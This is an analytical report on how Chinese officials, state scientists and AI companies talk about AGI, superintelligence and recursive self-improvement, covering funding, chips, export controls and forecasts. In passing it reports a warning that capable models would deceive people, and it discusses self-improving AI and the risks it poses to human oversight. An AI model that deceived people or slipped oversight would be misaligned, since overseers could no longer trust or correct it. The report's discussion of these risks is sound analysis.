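The Chinese figures count capital that managers may invest over many years. If the Bank of China and the venture capital guidance fund spent their full amounts evenly, and only on AI, the total would be about $35 billion a year, or a twentieth of the American figure. Adding $20 billion a year for the older government venture funds would bring the total to less than a tenth. The comparison is unfair to China in one respect, since it sets Chinese state money against American private money and leaves out what Chinese companies spend. In early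 2025, Alibaba alone announced 380 billion yuan of spending over three years, but that is about $17.5 billion a year, less than Google spent in 2024.

The gap remains under any reasonable way of counting, but it reflects the resources of American technology companies more than the beliefs of Chinese officials. The US government doesn't fund most American frontier training, and nobody concludes from this that it thinks AGI is distant. A better test is to compare how Chinese officials treat AGI with how they treat a technology they are plainly determined to have.

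### Chips as the model of a national effort

The new whole-nation system is named after an older method of mobilisation. The usual example is "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced China's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. The state chose the goal, assigned the scientists and paid for everything. In the new version, companies do much of the work and the state supplies capital, customers and protection from foreign competitors.

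State support is clearest in chips. The Big Fund has invested along the whole supply chain, including in the chipmaker SMIC, the memory producer YMTC, and equipment makers such as NAURA and Piotech. Officials have renewed it twice, with a larger sum each time. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for "unconventional measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in chips. Some local governments subsidise companies' use of domestic computing power. Beijing also limited imports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, after Washington relaxed its ban on selling it to China.

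China has not publicly announced a named AGI programme. The closest is Xi's July 2026 call for major engineering projects in AI, which did not specify what they should build. According to the ChinaTalk sceptic, an earlier AI "megaproject" was about $300 million divided among dozens of small research projects. In the general AI category of its 2023 competition, the industry ministry asked for computing centres with 1,024 graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training, by 2025. By then, American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

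China has no known budget line for AGI and no central laboratory, and its national AI fund is for the AI industry in general. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen all receive state support, but none appears to direct the others. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies. The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body, would be the natural choice to run a national programme, but its head, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". He may have been reassuring foreigners, as the ChinaTalk believer objects.

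Cities and companies, rather than the central government, pool computing power. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, and says that they went to many small centres that were often underused. It concluded that the sceptic had the stronger case, but that its view might change if the government began to centralise resources radically and changed its public tone. The tone has since become stronger. There is less evidence of centralisation, though officials are to study ultra-large clusters under the Five-Year Plan, and the city of Beijing wants one with more than 100,000 domestic chips.

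### What could be hidden

A secret programme would leave few traces in these sources. Officials can keep documents secret, the military doesn't publish detailed research budgets, and over 90% of the national AI fund's capital is either unspent or untraceable. The fund's managers also have ordinary reasons for discretion, since a Chinese state shareholder can cause trouble for a company that wants American customers or chips.

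The state could conceal a few hundred researchers working on brain-inspired AI, or a classified contract with a private laboratory, more easily than a very large training cluster. Such a cluster needs as much electricity as a small city and tens of thousands of advanced chips, which Chinese companies complain they can't get enough of. Suppliers, grid operators and rival laboratories would probably notice it. A hidden effort on the American scale therefore seems unlikely, although a modest one is quite possible.

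The state might also see no need for its own programme. If DeepSeek and its competitors can make progress with private money, officials could let them continue and step in later. The fund's small stakes in model developers would fit this approach, but they could also have a simpler explanation, which is that its managers wanted shares in fashionable companies.

### How American export controls confuse the evidence

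According to Brookings, American controls on Nvidia's best chips help make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match their American competitors' computing power. Low spending could therefore mean either little interest in AGI or a lack of hardware, so it is as ambiguous as the focus on using AI.

Low spending doesn't imply weak models, either. According to Brookings, DeepSeek's V3.2 relates the parts of a text to each other more efficiently, and came close to OpenAI's GPT-5 on difficult reasoning with far less computing power. Moonshot trained a model to work with less precise numbers, which take up less memory. Some of the gains may have come from training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported. A government could reasonably conclude from this that its laboratories didn't need a $100 billion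 cluster yet.

One way around the problem is to look at choices that the American controls leave to China, such as how to distribute the chips it has. The ChinaTalk sceptic argues that if anyone in power had been convinced that AGI was imminent, someone would have gathered the scattered chips into a few large centres. The argument is good, but it dates from early 2025, and the chips would be hard to combine because they belong to many owners and come in different types that don't work well together.

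The limit on H200 imports is better evidence. Washington had made more computing power available, and Beijing turned some of it down to protect Chinese chipmakers. That makes sense for officials who think the competition will last ten years or more, since a domestic chip industry takes about that long to build. It makes much less sense for officials who expect AGI in two or three years and believe the first country to have it will gain a lasting advantage, because they would want every chip they could get.

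Officials may instead have limited imports because they distrust hardware that Washington could cut off again, or because they think Chinese laboratories can rent enough capacity abroad. The draft export controls of October 2026 give some support to the second explanation, because they would make it easy for Chinese companies to send technology to computing centres they build and run overseas. Even so, the import limit is probably the strongest sign in the spending and trade record that Beijing isn't planning around AGI in the next few years.

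### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The AI entries concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to Xinhua. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones.

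| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Models trained on "core" national data | Prohibited |
| Models trained on "important" data, a less sensitive class | Restricted |
| Agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure | Prohibited |
| Other agents above a set level of performance | Restricted |
| AI that writes and alters malicious code | Prohibited |
| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
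| Design of advanced AI chips; fast links for large clusters | Restricted |

Several of these details come from Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article by a commentary account with links to the state broadcaster. Yuyuan Tantian also reports numerical thresholds, including training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, models with more than 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and abilities among the world's top ten. The United States used the same number of operations in 2023 to decide which developers had to report to the government. These three thresholds measure size or rank and don't refer to human-level ability. The term general AI doesn't appear in the commerce ministry's published answers to reporters.

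The ministry said foreign customers can go on using restricted Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, because the technology itself stays in China. Installing such a model on a foreign customer's own servers would count as an export. The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases would still need a licence, but it would be automatic, and the ministry says companies could get it almost as soon as they report the release.

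Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another model developer, both registered within a week and went ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing. The account is close to the government and was responding to claims that China was closing itself off, so it had good reason to choose reassuring examples.

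The controls show that officials consider AI strategically important, but they are weaker evidence that officials expect AGI. The same draft covers 12 solar technologies and five in biomedicine, so it looks like a list of fields where China has something worth protecting. The ministry justified the AI entries partly with Xi's language from July about keeping AI "always under human control", but its main example was hostile groups using malicious code, a danger that today's models already pose.

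Commercial rivalry was also a motive. In July OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarised reports that the commerce ministry had asked Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others how to stop Western buyers from acquiring Chinese technology and leading start-ups. The October registration rule covers such takeovers, in which a foreign owner gains control of a technology's Chinese owner.

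The clearest evidence against an official belief that AGI is near is the government's treatment of open-source releases. Anyone can copy a published model, including the American military, and its developer can't take it back. A government that expected one of the next few models to match people at most cognitive work would be unlikely to promise near-instant approval for publishing it. But that promise is only in a draft, and a ministry that knows about each release in advance could also start refusing. The balance between openness and control was unsettled before October. At the Shanghai conference in July, heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which suggested that this openness might not last. A month later, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*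 that Beijing wanted both openness and control and hadn't yet decided how to combine them.

Limits on people are harder to document. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The instruction doesn't appear in any published rule, and it could reflect a fear of arrests or leaks as much as any view about AGI. It fits the October draft, in which finished models can leave the country fairly easily but chip designs and company ownership can't. A published model lets a competitor use what a Chinese laboratory has already made, but the laboratory's engineers could help the competitor build the next one.

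## Dates for AGI given by state scientists and advisers

No published document from the Party leadership, the State Council or a ministry appears to give a date for AGI, and that includes the 2017 plan, the AI Plus opinions and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. Chan, reviewing policy texts in February 2026, found timelines for adopting AI but none for AI reaching a particular level of ability. Johnson writes that the AI Plus opinions tied the Party's AGI goal to milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035, but the State Council set those milestones for the use of AI.

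Below the central level, Beijing and Anhui gave 2025 as a date for forms of general AI that they did not define. ChinaTalk notes that the 2023 *People's Daily* article explaining general AI described the technology as still in its "early stages", which hints at timing. Unpublished documents may contain real forecasts. Scientists with state posts are freer to name a year in public, but few do.

### What the scientists have said

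| Scientist | Post | Statement | What counts as AGI | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun | Head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence; national political adviser | March 2023 | A "truly generally intelligent entity" | A contest of "the next ten to twenty years" |
| Zhu Songchun | The same | July 2026 | AI that can do unlimited tasks, sets its own and acts on its own values | None |
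| Gao Wen | Head of Pengcheng Laboratory | February 2025 | "Strong AI" | None |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University | October 2025 | Reached in stages | First stage in about four years |
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua; member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | July 2026 | Not discussed | None |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Academy's Institute of Automation | Survey of 2021, published in 2023 | AI at human level in all respects | 2050, his respondents' most common answer |

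Zhang Ya-Qin comes closest to giving a year. Tsinghua University PBC School of Finance's *Min Zhu and Zhang Ya-Qin Discuss the “AI+” Era* (2025) reports a conversation in which he set out a timeline for AGI that starts at about four years, or roughly 2029. In the same conversation, he credited recent progress to tokenization (cutting data into small units that a model can process), scaling, and the new abilities that emerge as models grow. He evidently thinks that present methods can take AI much further. He expects robots to take longer. In June 2026 he said that "physical AI", which includes robots and self-driving cars, was about five years from a breakthrough like ChatGPT's, according to Yicai's *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*. ChatGPT was far from human-level when it came out, so he presumably expects robots to match people well after 2031.

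Yao, a Turing Award winner, gave research priorities but no date for AGI. In China Daily's *Experts weigh in on AI* (2026), he called AI for science the most promising direction for the next three to five years and expected great progress in quantum AI within five to ten years. He also listed AI safety and "AI for AI" as open fields. The lack of a date doesn't mean that he thinks powerful AI is remote. In 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research institute that works on AI risk.

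Gao Wen's statement carries more political weight, because he published it in the *People's Daily* and had once briefed Xi on AI. According to ChinaTalk, he wrote that AI was in a transition from weak to strong and called it a "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers. Such a transition could take five years or fifty, so the statement is mainly evidence that a senior state scientist takes strong AI seriously.

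The ministry think tanks provide little information about dates. Chan notes that the state research institute CAICT discussed AGI explicitly in its January 2026 industry report, but he cites no date from it.

The date given for AGI depends heavily on how it is defined. In December 2026 the economist Zhu Jiaming, who is not a state scientist, told a business conference in Hefei that the AGI era had begun that year. He argued that the best models had crossed a threshold in generality, autonomy and creativity at the same time, and that the length of task they could complete alone had risen from a few hours to about 40 in little more than a year (张, 2026, *经济学家朱嘉明：2026年人工智能进入AGI时代*). Generality, autonomy and creativity are also three of the four qualities in the *Economic Daily*'s definition of general AI. Because that definition sets no thresholds, anyone impressed by the latest models can say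 that general AI has arrived.

### Zhu Songchun's "Two Bombs, One Satellite" proposal

Zhu Songchun made his only statement with a span of years in March 2023, as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the advisory body that meets alongside the legislature. In a proposal reported in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'*, he asked the state to raise AGI to the level of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era nuclear and satellite programme. He said AGI's influence was equivalent to an "atomic bomb" in information technology, and that it would be China's "ace in the hole" if China reached it first. He wanted national planning of research, industry and investment funds, all under domestic control.

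In 2023, Zhu described the next ten to twenty years, ending between 2033 and 2043, as a period of competition, but he didn't say that AGI would arrive within it. He based his case for urgency on American spending and a change of mood. Six months earlier, he said, many Chinese experts had thought AGI unreachable, and then ChatGPT made the public think it was close. He didn't share the reasoning behind that impression, since by his own account he was already arguing that language models would not lead naturally to AGI.

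At the March 2024 meetings, a year later, he made the same case in the leadership's terms. He called AGI a typical example of "new quality productive forces", Xi's slogan for growth driven by technological breakthroughs (CGTN, 2024). *What CPPCC members say* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) also quotes him speaking of a technological path that "suits China's national conditions".

By July 2026, Zhu Songchun was attacking the idea of an AGI race. His speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, published as *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026), describes the race as a story that Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington tell to draw the world's capital into American data centres, chips and power grids. He listed exaggerated warnings of human extinction among the marketing techniques and repeated an industry joke about "Oppenheimer-style marketing". Three years earlier, he had himself used a comparison with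 the atomic bomb to ask for state support. He may have changed his mind about how useful the comparison was, but the contrast is a reason not to treat either statement as a neutral forecast, as is the fact that in both he was arguing for the approach his own institute works on.

### A survey from 2021

The only sizeable Chinese survey on the question, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), collected 1,032 valid answers between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Zeng and Sun distributed the questionnaire openly, partly through WeChat, so the respondents were interested Chinese people, only some of whom were AI researchers. About 29% worked in AI, as scholars or developers, and 38% came from professions outside science and scholarship.

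Zeng and Sun asked when respondents expected "strong AI", which they defined as AI that matches people in every respect or surpasses them. The most common answer was 2050, followed by "after 2120". They don't report a median. Most respondents did not expect strong AI within ten years.

They conclude that Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than foreign ones, but their comparison doesn't support this. They compare the 89% of their respondents who chose "after 2120" or an earlier date with a foreign survey in which the 90% mark fell around 2109. Because "after 2120" has no end, the 89% includes everyone who thought strong AI would ever come, so it isn't comparable with the foreign figure. Some of the 89% may even have doubted that strong AI was possible and chosen the latest date available, since only about three-quarters of respondents said it was possible.

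*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) is a better comparison. It surveyed machine learning researchers in late 2019 and used a similar definition, machines able to do every, or almost every, task that people can do now. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. Judging by Zeng and Sun's description of the answers, the Chinese median was probably 2050 or later, which is compatible with 2060, so this comparison provides no good evidence that Chinese respondents were more cautious.

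Foreign researchers have since given earlier dates. In a 2023 survey, the middle estimate for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. The review also warns that answers vary greatly with the wording of the question. When asked about the automation of every occupation, respondents to the same survey put the 50% point at 2116. Zhu's remark about his colleagues' change of mood suggests that Chinese researchers may have moved their dates too, but the Chinese survey does not seem to have been repeated.

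Zeng and Sun asked 63 respondents with academic honours which animal "autonomous AI", meaning AI that adapts to challenges in its environment, could match by 2030. About 27% thought autonomous AI would not exist by then, 21% said at most a fruit fly and 16% a rat. Under 5%, apparently three people, said a human. By this measure, a chatbot that passes a law exam could still rank below an insect, because it doesn't have to survive in an environment.

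### The dispute over routes

In an interview with Tencent's technology news service, *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (2026), Zhu says that language models capture statistical associations in sequences of words. He argues that general intelligence also needs a stable model of the world, an understanding of causes, and goals of its own. In his view, more data won't supply these because a system's cognitive architecture limits what it can learn, just as no amount of training gives an animal abilities its architecture doesn't allow. He compares scaling to giving a student piles of exam papers in advance, which raises the marks without teaching the student to think.

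Zhu's alternative has three parts: a cognitive architecture, a set of abilities such as perception and movement, and a system of values that makes the agent choose one goal over another. He calls the method "small data, big tasks" in Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview that CSET translated. The translators' term "general purpose AI" describes his goal poorly, because he wants AI with a range of thought equivalent to a human's. CSET found that his institute has chosen not to build very large language models.

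Zhu's team has also designed a way to measure progress. In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) propose testing AGI through physical and social interaction in a changing environment. According to Yuan, the idea comes from the tests psychologists use to follow infants' development, and it covers values as well as abilities. By the team's own measure, some abilities of their simulated girl, Tong Tong, have reached the level of a five- or six-year-old. A scale like this could support a forecast of when she will reach an adult's level, but Zhu has not published one. He thinks the last obstacle will be social intelligence, or the ability to understand other people's intentions, hints and obligations.

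Much of the distance he sees to AGI comes from his definition. A model that did most office work better than people, but only when told to, would be AGI in the usual English sense but would fail his test because it doesn't generate its own tasks. His technical claim also looks weaker than it did in 2023. In the interview he lists long-term planning among the unsolved problems of software agents, but models that work alone for about 40 hours have made at least a good deal of progress on it. Tong Tong has no comparable commercial or scientific record. When the interviewer asked whether the whole approach was an academic gamble, he replied that original research needs time and shouldn't be judged by early revenue.

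Other state scientists disagree with him, and state science as a whole hasn't turned away from large models. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, discussed the academy's Emu3 model in an interview that Geopolitechs published in English as *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. Emu3 applies the method behind language models, which is to predict the next piece of data, to images and video, and the same framework can control robots. Huang thinks the path to AGI "has been found" and that the next step is to explore it fully. According to Johnson, the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up an AGI software centre in 2024 to study how large models work.

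The dispute helps to explain why officials write about "paths" to general AI, though they did so before the argument over scaling began. Hannas and Chang found that a 2016 notice on national science programmes mentioned AI but did not count it among the major projects, which did include brain science and brain-inspired research. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) distinguished five theoretical paths to general AI some months before ChatGPT was released. Officials writing on the subject in 2026 therefore had several established research communities to satisfy, each with its own laboratories and grants. The phrase "explore development paths" suits all of them, including Huang, who thinks the path is known but not yet fully explored.

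Doubts about scaling may lead Chinese forecasters to give later dates for AGI, but this is less certain. Zhang, who accepts scaling, gives the nearest date, and Zhu, who rejects it, gives none. This fits the explanation, but two people are too few to establish it.

### What the forecasts count for in policy

Forecasts by state scientists and proposals by CPPCC members have no official standing. Scientists influence leaders mainly by lecturing to them. DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* translates one such briefing from 2018, which opens by praising the 2017 plan and Xi's statements on AI before turning to the science. A lecturer has little reason to mention a date that the leadership hasn't adopted.

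Requests for a national AGI programme are a better test of influence. The Politburo promoted general AI eight weeks after Zhu's proposal, but ChatGPT alone would explain that, and the leaders announced nothing on the scale of the nuclear programme. In March 2024 Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of iFlytek and a delegate to the legislature, proposed a state-level AGI development plan to narrow the gap with the United States, according to Global Times' *China ought to formulate AGI development plan* (2024). No such plan has appeared. ChinaTalk's *Two Sessions on AI* said at the time that proposals for basic research on AGI tended to be sidelined because the government was concentrating on industry.

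More recently, Zhu told Tencent's reporter that China must have its own chips but shouldn't blame everything on a shortage of them, and that buying chips and building computing centres without real uses wastes money. Officials may find this message easier to accept, whether or not Zhu is right about language models, because the government can't buy enough advanced chips and its leader has complained about duplicated computing projects.

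## What Chinese AI companies say about AGI and superintelligence

The heads of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI more openly than state scientists do, and two of them have estimated how many years away it is. Their vocabulary has also changed quickly. In September 2026, two of the largest developers, Alibaba and Zhipu, publicly described work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Under the Five-Year Plan approved six months earlier, officials are only to explore paths to general AI.

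| Speaker | Date | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Li, Baidu | May 2024 | AGI is more than ten years away |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | July 2024 | AGI is the aim; it may take two, five or ten years |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | September 2025 | AGI is certain; superintelligence is the goal |
| Luo Fuli, Xiaomi | March 2026 | "Self-evolution" will be the biggest AI trend of the next year |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement is still far off, but its smallest loop exists |
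| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement is the path to superintelligence |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | November 2026 | It is a critical path to AGI and brings new risks for human oversight |

### Aims and dates

Liang has been the most direct about wanting AGI. In his July 2024 interview he said that it would come within his generation's lifetime. He said DeepSeek had no agreed route to it and was betting on three things: mathematics and code, multimodal AI, and natural language. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* lists the same three bets. Liang compared mathematics and code to Go because a computer can check the answers, so a system might become very capable by teaching itself. Two years later, other Chinese developers were making much the same argument for self-improvement.

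Li gave his estimate at a technology conference in Paris, where he was disputing forecasts of two to five years. He has long urged Chinese developers to build applications instead of competing over models. His estimate came before agents could work alone for a day or more, so it is weak evidence of what Baidu expects now.

At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, Wu went further than either of them, treating AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence. According to Qian, who works at the Oxford China Policy Lab, Wu argued that AI can't keep improving itself from a fixed stock of data, which contains only what people have already expressed. It would need to learn from the physical world. With enough feedback, it could build its own training infrastructure and redesign its own models.

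At the same conference a year later, Wu said that machines now do less than 3% as much thinking as people and would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much (Yicai Global, *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*, 2026). This is a forecast of quantity and does not imply superintelligence, because a very large number of copies of a modest model could do that much thinking without any of them being cleverer than a person. Wu compared AI to electricity in 1900, when the first task was to build power stations and grids. He named models, chips and cloud computing, all of which Alibaba sells, as the equivalents.

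Other companies say less about AGI or define it in ways that suit their own research. Yan Junjie of MiniMax calls AGI inherently multimodal, and his company has long worked on multimodal models. ByteDance describes world models as one route to AGI, and Qian reports that Tencent has also invested heavily in them. Moonshot has concentrated on coding agents.

Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, is closest to the official line. He says that China uses AI to solve practical development problems, while the United States pursues AGI to answer philosophical questions about human existence. Huawei sells equipment to factories, mines and phone networks, so his view suits his company's business, as Wu's suits Alibaba's.

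### The turn to self-improvement

Chinese companies were working on AI that improves itself before they used the term "recursive self-improvement". In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that records how agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The system also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its newly committed code. Qian points out that neither organization mentioned recursive self-improvement. The institute described its work in terms of the AI Plus targets.

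The term spread within a few months. In March 2026 Luo, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, told policymakers and investors at the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum that there was now an "implementable and actionable path" to models that evolve by themselves (Chow 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). By December, 钛媒体's *RSI来了，AGI还远吗？* described recursive self-improvement as the new hot field for AI start-ups and the most disputed of the year's fashionable terms.

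The fullest Chinese account of AI that can build its successors is "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report that 35 researchers posted on 10 September 2026. Some of them work at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the report's five levels.

1. AI carries out improvements that people designed.
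2. AI finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. AI decides what the model should learn next.
4. AI decides how the model adapts after release.
5. AI redesigns the process of improvement itself.

The researchers sorted 491 published papers into these levels, placing 75.4% at the first two and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at the fifth. The last figure is less significant than it may sound, because a paper can try out a Level 5 method on a small problem. Nobody has yet shown steady gains over several generations of models. The researchers regard coding as the clearest route because software tests give immediate feedback, while feedback in robotics, science and medicine is slower and more expensive.

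The full headline of CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) includes the phrase "without human intervention", which overstates the plan, because even at Level 5 people can set the objectives, protect the tests from tampering, control access to resources and veto a release. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the researchers hope that self-improvement will help with the rising cost of developing advanced models, which is a pressing concern for laboratories short of chips.

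American companies treat the same prospect as a danger to plan for. Under its safety policy, OpenAI would halt further development if AI research became fully automated, until it had defined suitable safeguards. The Chinese report ranks systems by how much of the research process AI controls. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also look at how fast or how cheaply AI does the research, which matters more for whether people can keep up. A Level 2 system could improve much faster than a Level 5 system.

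### What the systems do today

| Developer | What the AI worked on | Result | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, GLM-5.3 | The software that runs GLM-5.3-Flash for customers | 3.2 times the throughput in two weeks | Set goals, built the tests, reviewed every high-risk change |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.8-Max | Its own training | 33 useful rounds in just over a month | None in the rounds |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.8-Max | Layout of one chip component | 42% less area after more than 60 hours | Supplied the specification |
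| MiniMax | The company's code | 80% of new code | Not stated |

The best-documented case is Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, which moved GLM-5.3-Flash onto more than 100,000 Chinese AI chips. Memory was tight, the connections between chips were slow, and engineers often had to guess where documentation was missing. An agent running on the larger GLM-5.3 helped tune the system. 爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026) reports that the cost per token ended up close to that on mainstream Nvidia chips.

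Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, said that the agent got stuck mainly because it couldn't identify why something had become worse, and seldom because it couldn't write code. A 20% fall in throughput shows that there is a fault but not where, and a full test of the system takes hours. His team therefore built many small tests that the agent could run quickly. They checked whether a calculation was right, where the time was going, or which of two options was faster under given conditions. Using these tests, the agent traced one delay to a software lock that stopped two operations from running at the same time. The fix cut the share of running time spent moving data from over 30% to under 1%, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026).

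Accounts differ on how much the agent did. Yicai reported that it did most of the work, while 爱范儿 reported that it analysed bottlenecks, proposed solutions and made some of the code changes. Tang's own description leaves a large role for people. He thinks engineers are moving from solving problems to designing feedback.

Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition, as with general AI. 虎嗅's *递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？* (2026), a survey on a Chinese business site, requires that the change last beyond the task in hand and that the improved system take part in the next round of improvement. Zhipu meets the first condition, since the faster software stays in use. It doesn't yet meet the second, because GLM-5.3 improved the software around a different model and was no more capable afterwards. It would meet the second if the tasks GLM-5.3 worked on became training material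 for its successor, as Zhipu intends.

Many researchers use the term more loosely. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on skills for robots, notes that in work on software agents the term now covers loops that improve a tool or a set of instructions while the model itself stays frozen. The paper places its own method in the first three of the five levels and explicitly does not claim the fifth.

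Alibaba makes a stronger claim, that Qwen3.8-Max worked on its own training by setting up the process, making the data, designing experiments and finding its own defects. The new version scored 45 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, up from 40, according to 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*. But Alibaba combined this self-training with other techniques, so its share of the five-point gain is unknown. It is also unclear whether later rounds produced more than earlier ones, or did so at lower cost.

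Research elsewhere suggests that substantial difficulties remain. In one experiment that 虎嗅 describes, a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own parameters and gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems, improving for eight rounds in a row. Smaller models gained nothing or were damaged. In another study, checking whether changes had worked accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost. This is a particular problem for Chinese laboratories, because automation doesn't remove the need for computing power if most of it goes on checking.

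The events of September also made outdated Qian's claim that Chinese researchers expect AGI to come through machines that learn from the physical world, and seldom present coding as the answer. This was a fair description of many of them in early 2026. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, had described a loop in which a model receives "hands and feet", acts on the world and learns from the results. But the loop Zhipu built runs on code and servers, and so does Alibaba's. The companies may still believe that robots will eventually be necessary, but they started with software, as the American laboratories did, probably because the feedback is faster.

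### Company words and state words

| Subject | Companies | State texts |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | AGI for DeepSeek and Zhipu; superintelligence for Alibaba; practical uses for Huawei | Explore paths to general AI; spread the use of AI |
| Date | Two to ten years (Liang); more than ten (Li) | None for AGI; 2027, 2030 and 2035 for the use of AI |
| Superintelligence | Wu's stated goal, with self-improvement as the path | Not a goal in the Five-Year Plan or the AI Plus opinions |
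| Risk | New risks for human oversight (Tang) | AI always under human control; measures to prevent loss of control (Xi) |

Company and official statements are most alike on risk. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang argued for self-improvement in November and also warned about oversight. This was less than four months after Xi's speech in Shanghai, and Tang's concern is a more specific form of Xi's. Tang was not necessarily following Xi, since American laboratories had been giving similar warnings for longer.

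Official texts now include several technical terms that companies use every day, and these terms describe products or quantities that officials can support or count. China has a national target for adopting AI agents. The city of Beijing has a goal for the number of tokens its data centres generate per unit of electricity, and it mentions world models in its rules on computing vouchers.

It is harder to tell who influenced whom on research. Qian sees the Five-Year Plan's list of multimodal AI, agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence as a sign that scientists' ideas about AGI are reaching China's leaders. Qian cites a 2025 speech in which Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua connected swarms of agents with collective intelligence. However, the State Council's 2017 plan already included swarm intelligence, so Zhang can't have introduced it. Qian's better example is Zhou Bowen, the director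 of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who spoke in 2024 of fusing general and specialist models on the way to AGI. The 2026 plan calls for general and industry-specific models to advance together. But an economic planner would obviously want both kinds of model whatever the route to AGI.

"Self-evolution" has a clearer history. Shanghai's 2025 call for research projects, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to issue almost a year before Luo's speech, already used the similar phrase "autonomous evolution". When a laboratory helps to write a call, its researchers' terms become official ones without any lobbying, and a company can then use them in front of officials without sounding out of step.

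Neither superintelligence nor recursive self-improvement has become part of China's national goals in the same way. A Party journal has discussed an "intelligence explosion", but as a risk. Superintelligence may be too speculative for planners who prefer measurable goals, or sound too much like the American idea of a race. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun rejected an American AI executive's September warnings about China and called for cooperation on global governance. The Rundown AI concludes that his answer concerned geopolitics, and that it remains unclear how much risk from self-improving AI Beijing would tolerate.

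Companies therefore use the state's wording when they want its money or customers, and mostly ignore it when they describe their own aims. Officials seem content with this. Wu has made superintelligence the theme of a large public conference two years in a row, and the state has kept investing in companies whose founders talk about AGI. This tolerance doesn't mean that officials endorse those aims. They would have little reason to object to a company president's ambitions if they thought AGI was distant, and might want the company to succeed if they thought it was near.

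### Meetings, shareholders and permits

Liang attended a symposium that Premier Li Qiang held in January 2025 on the draft government work report, and Xi's meeting with private entrepreneurs the following month, where Ren spoke. The official summaries covered the economy and the treatment of private business and did not mention AGI. The invitations show that the leadership valued DeepSeek, but not what Liang said at the meetings or whether his aim for the company was a reason he was invited.

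State shareholding is a similarly loose connection. The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek, for example, is too small to set a research agenda.

Permits affect companies more directly, but in registration and security assessments regulators look mainly at what a chatbot might write. A developer neither gains nor loses in this process by calling its model a step towards AGI, even at a conference, which may be one reason official and company language can differ so much.

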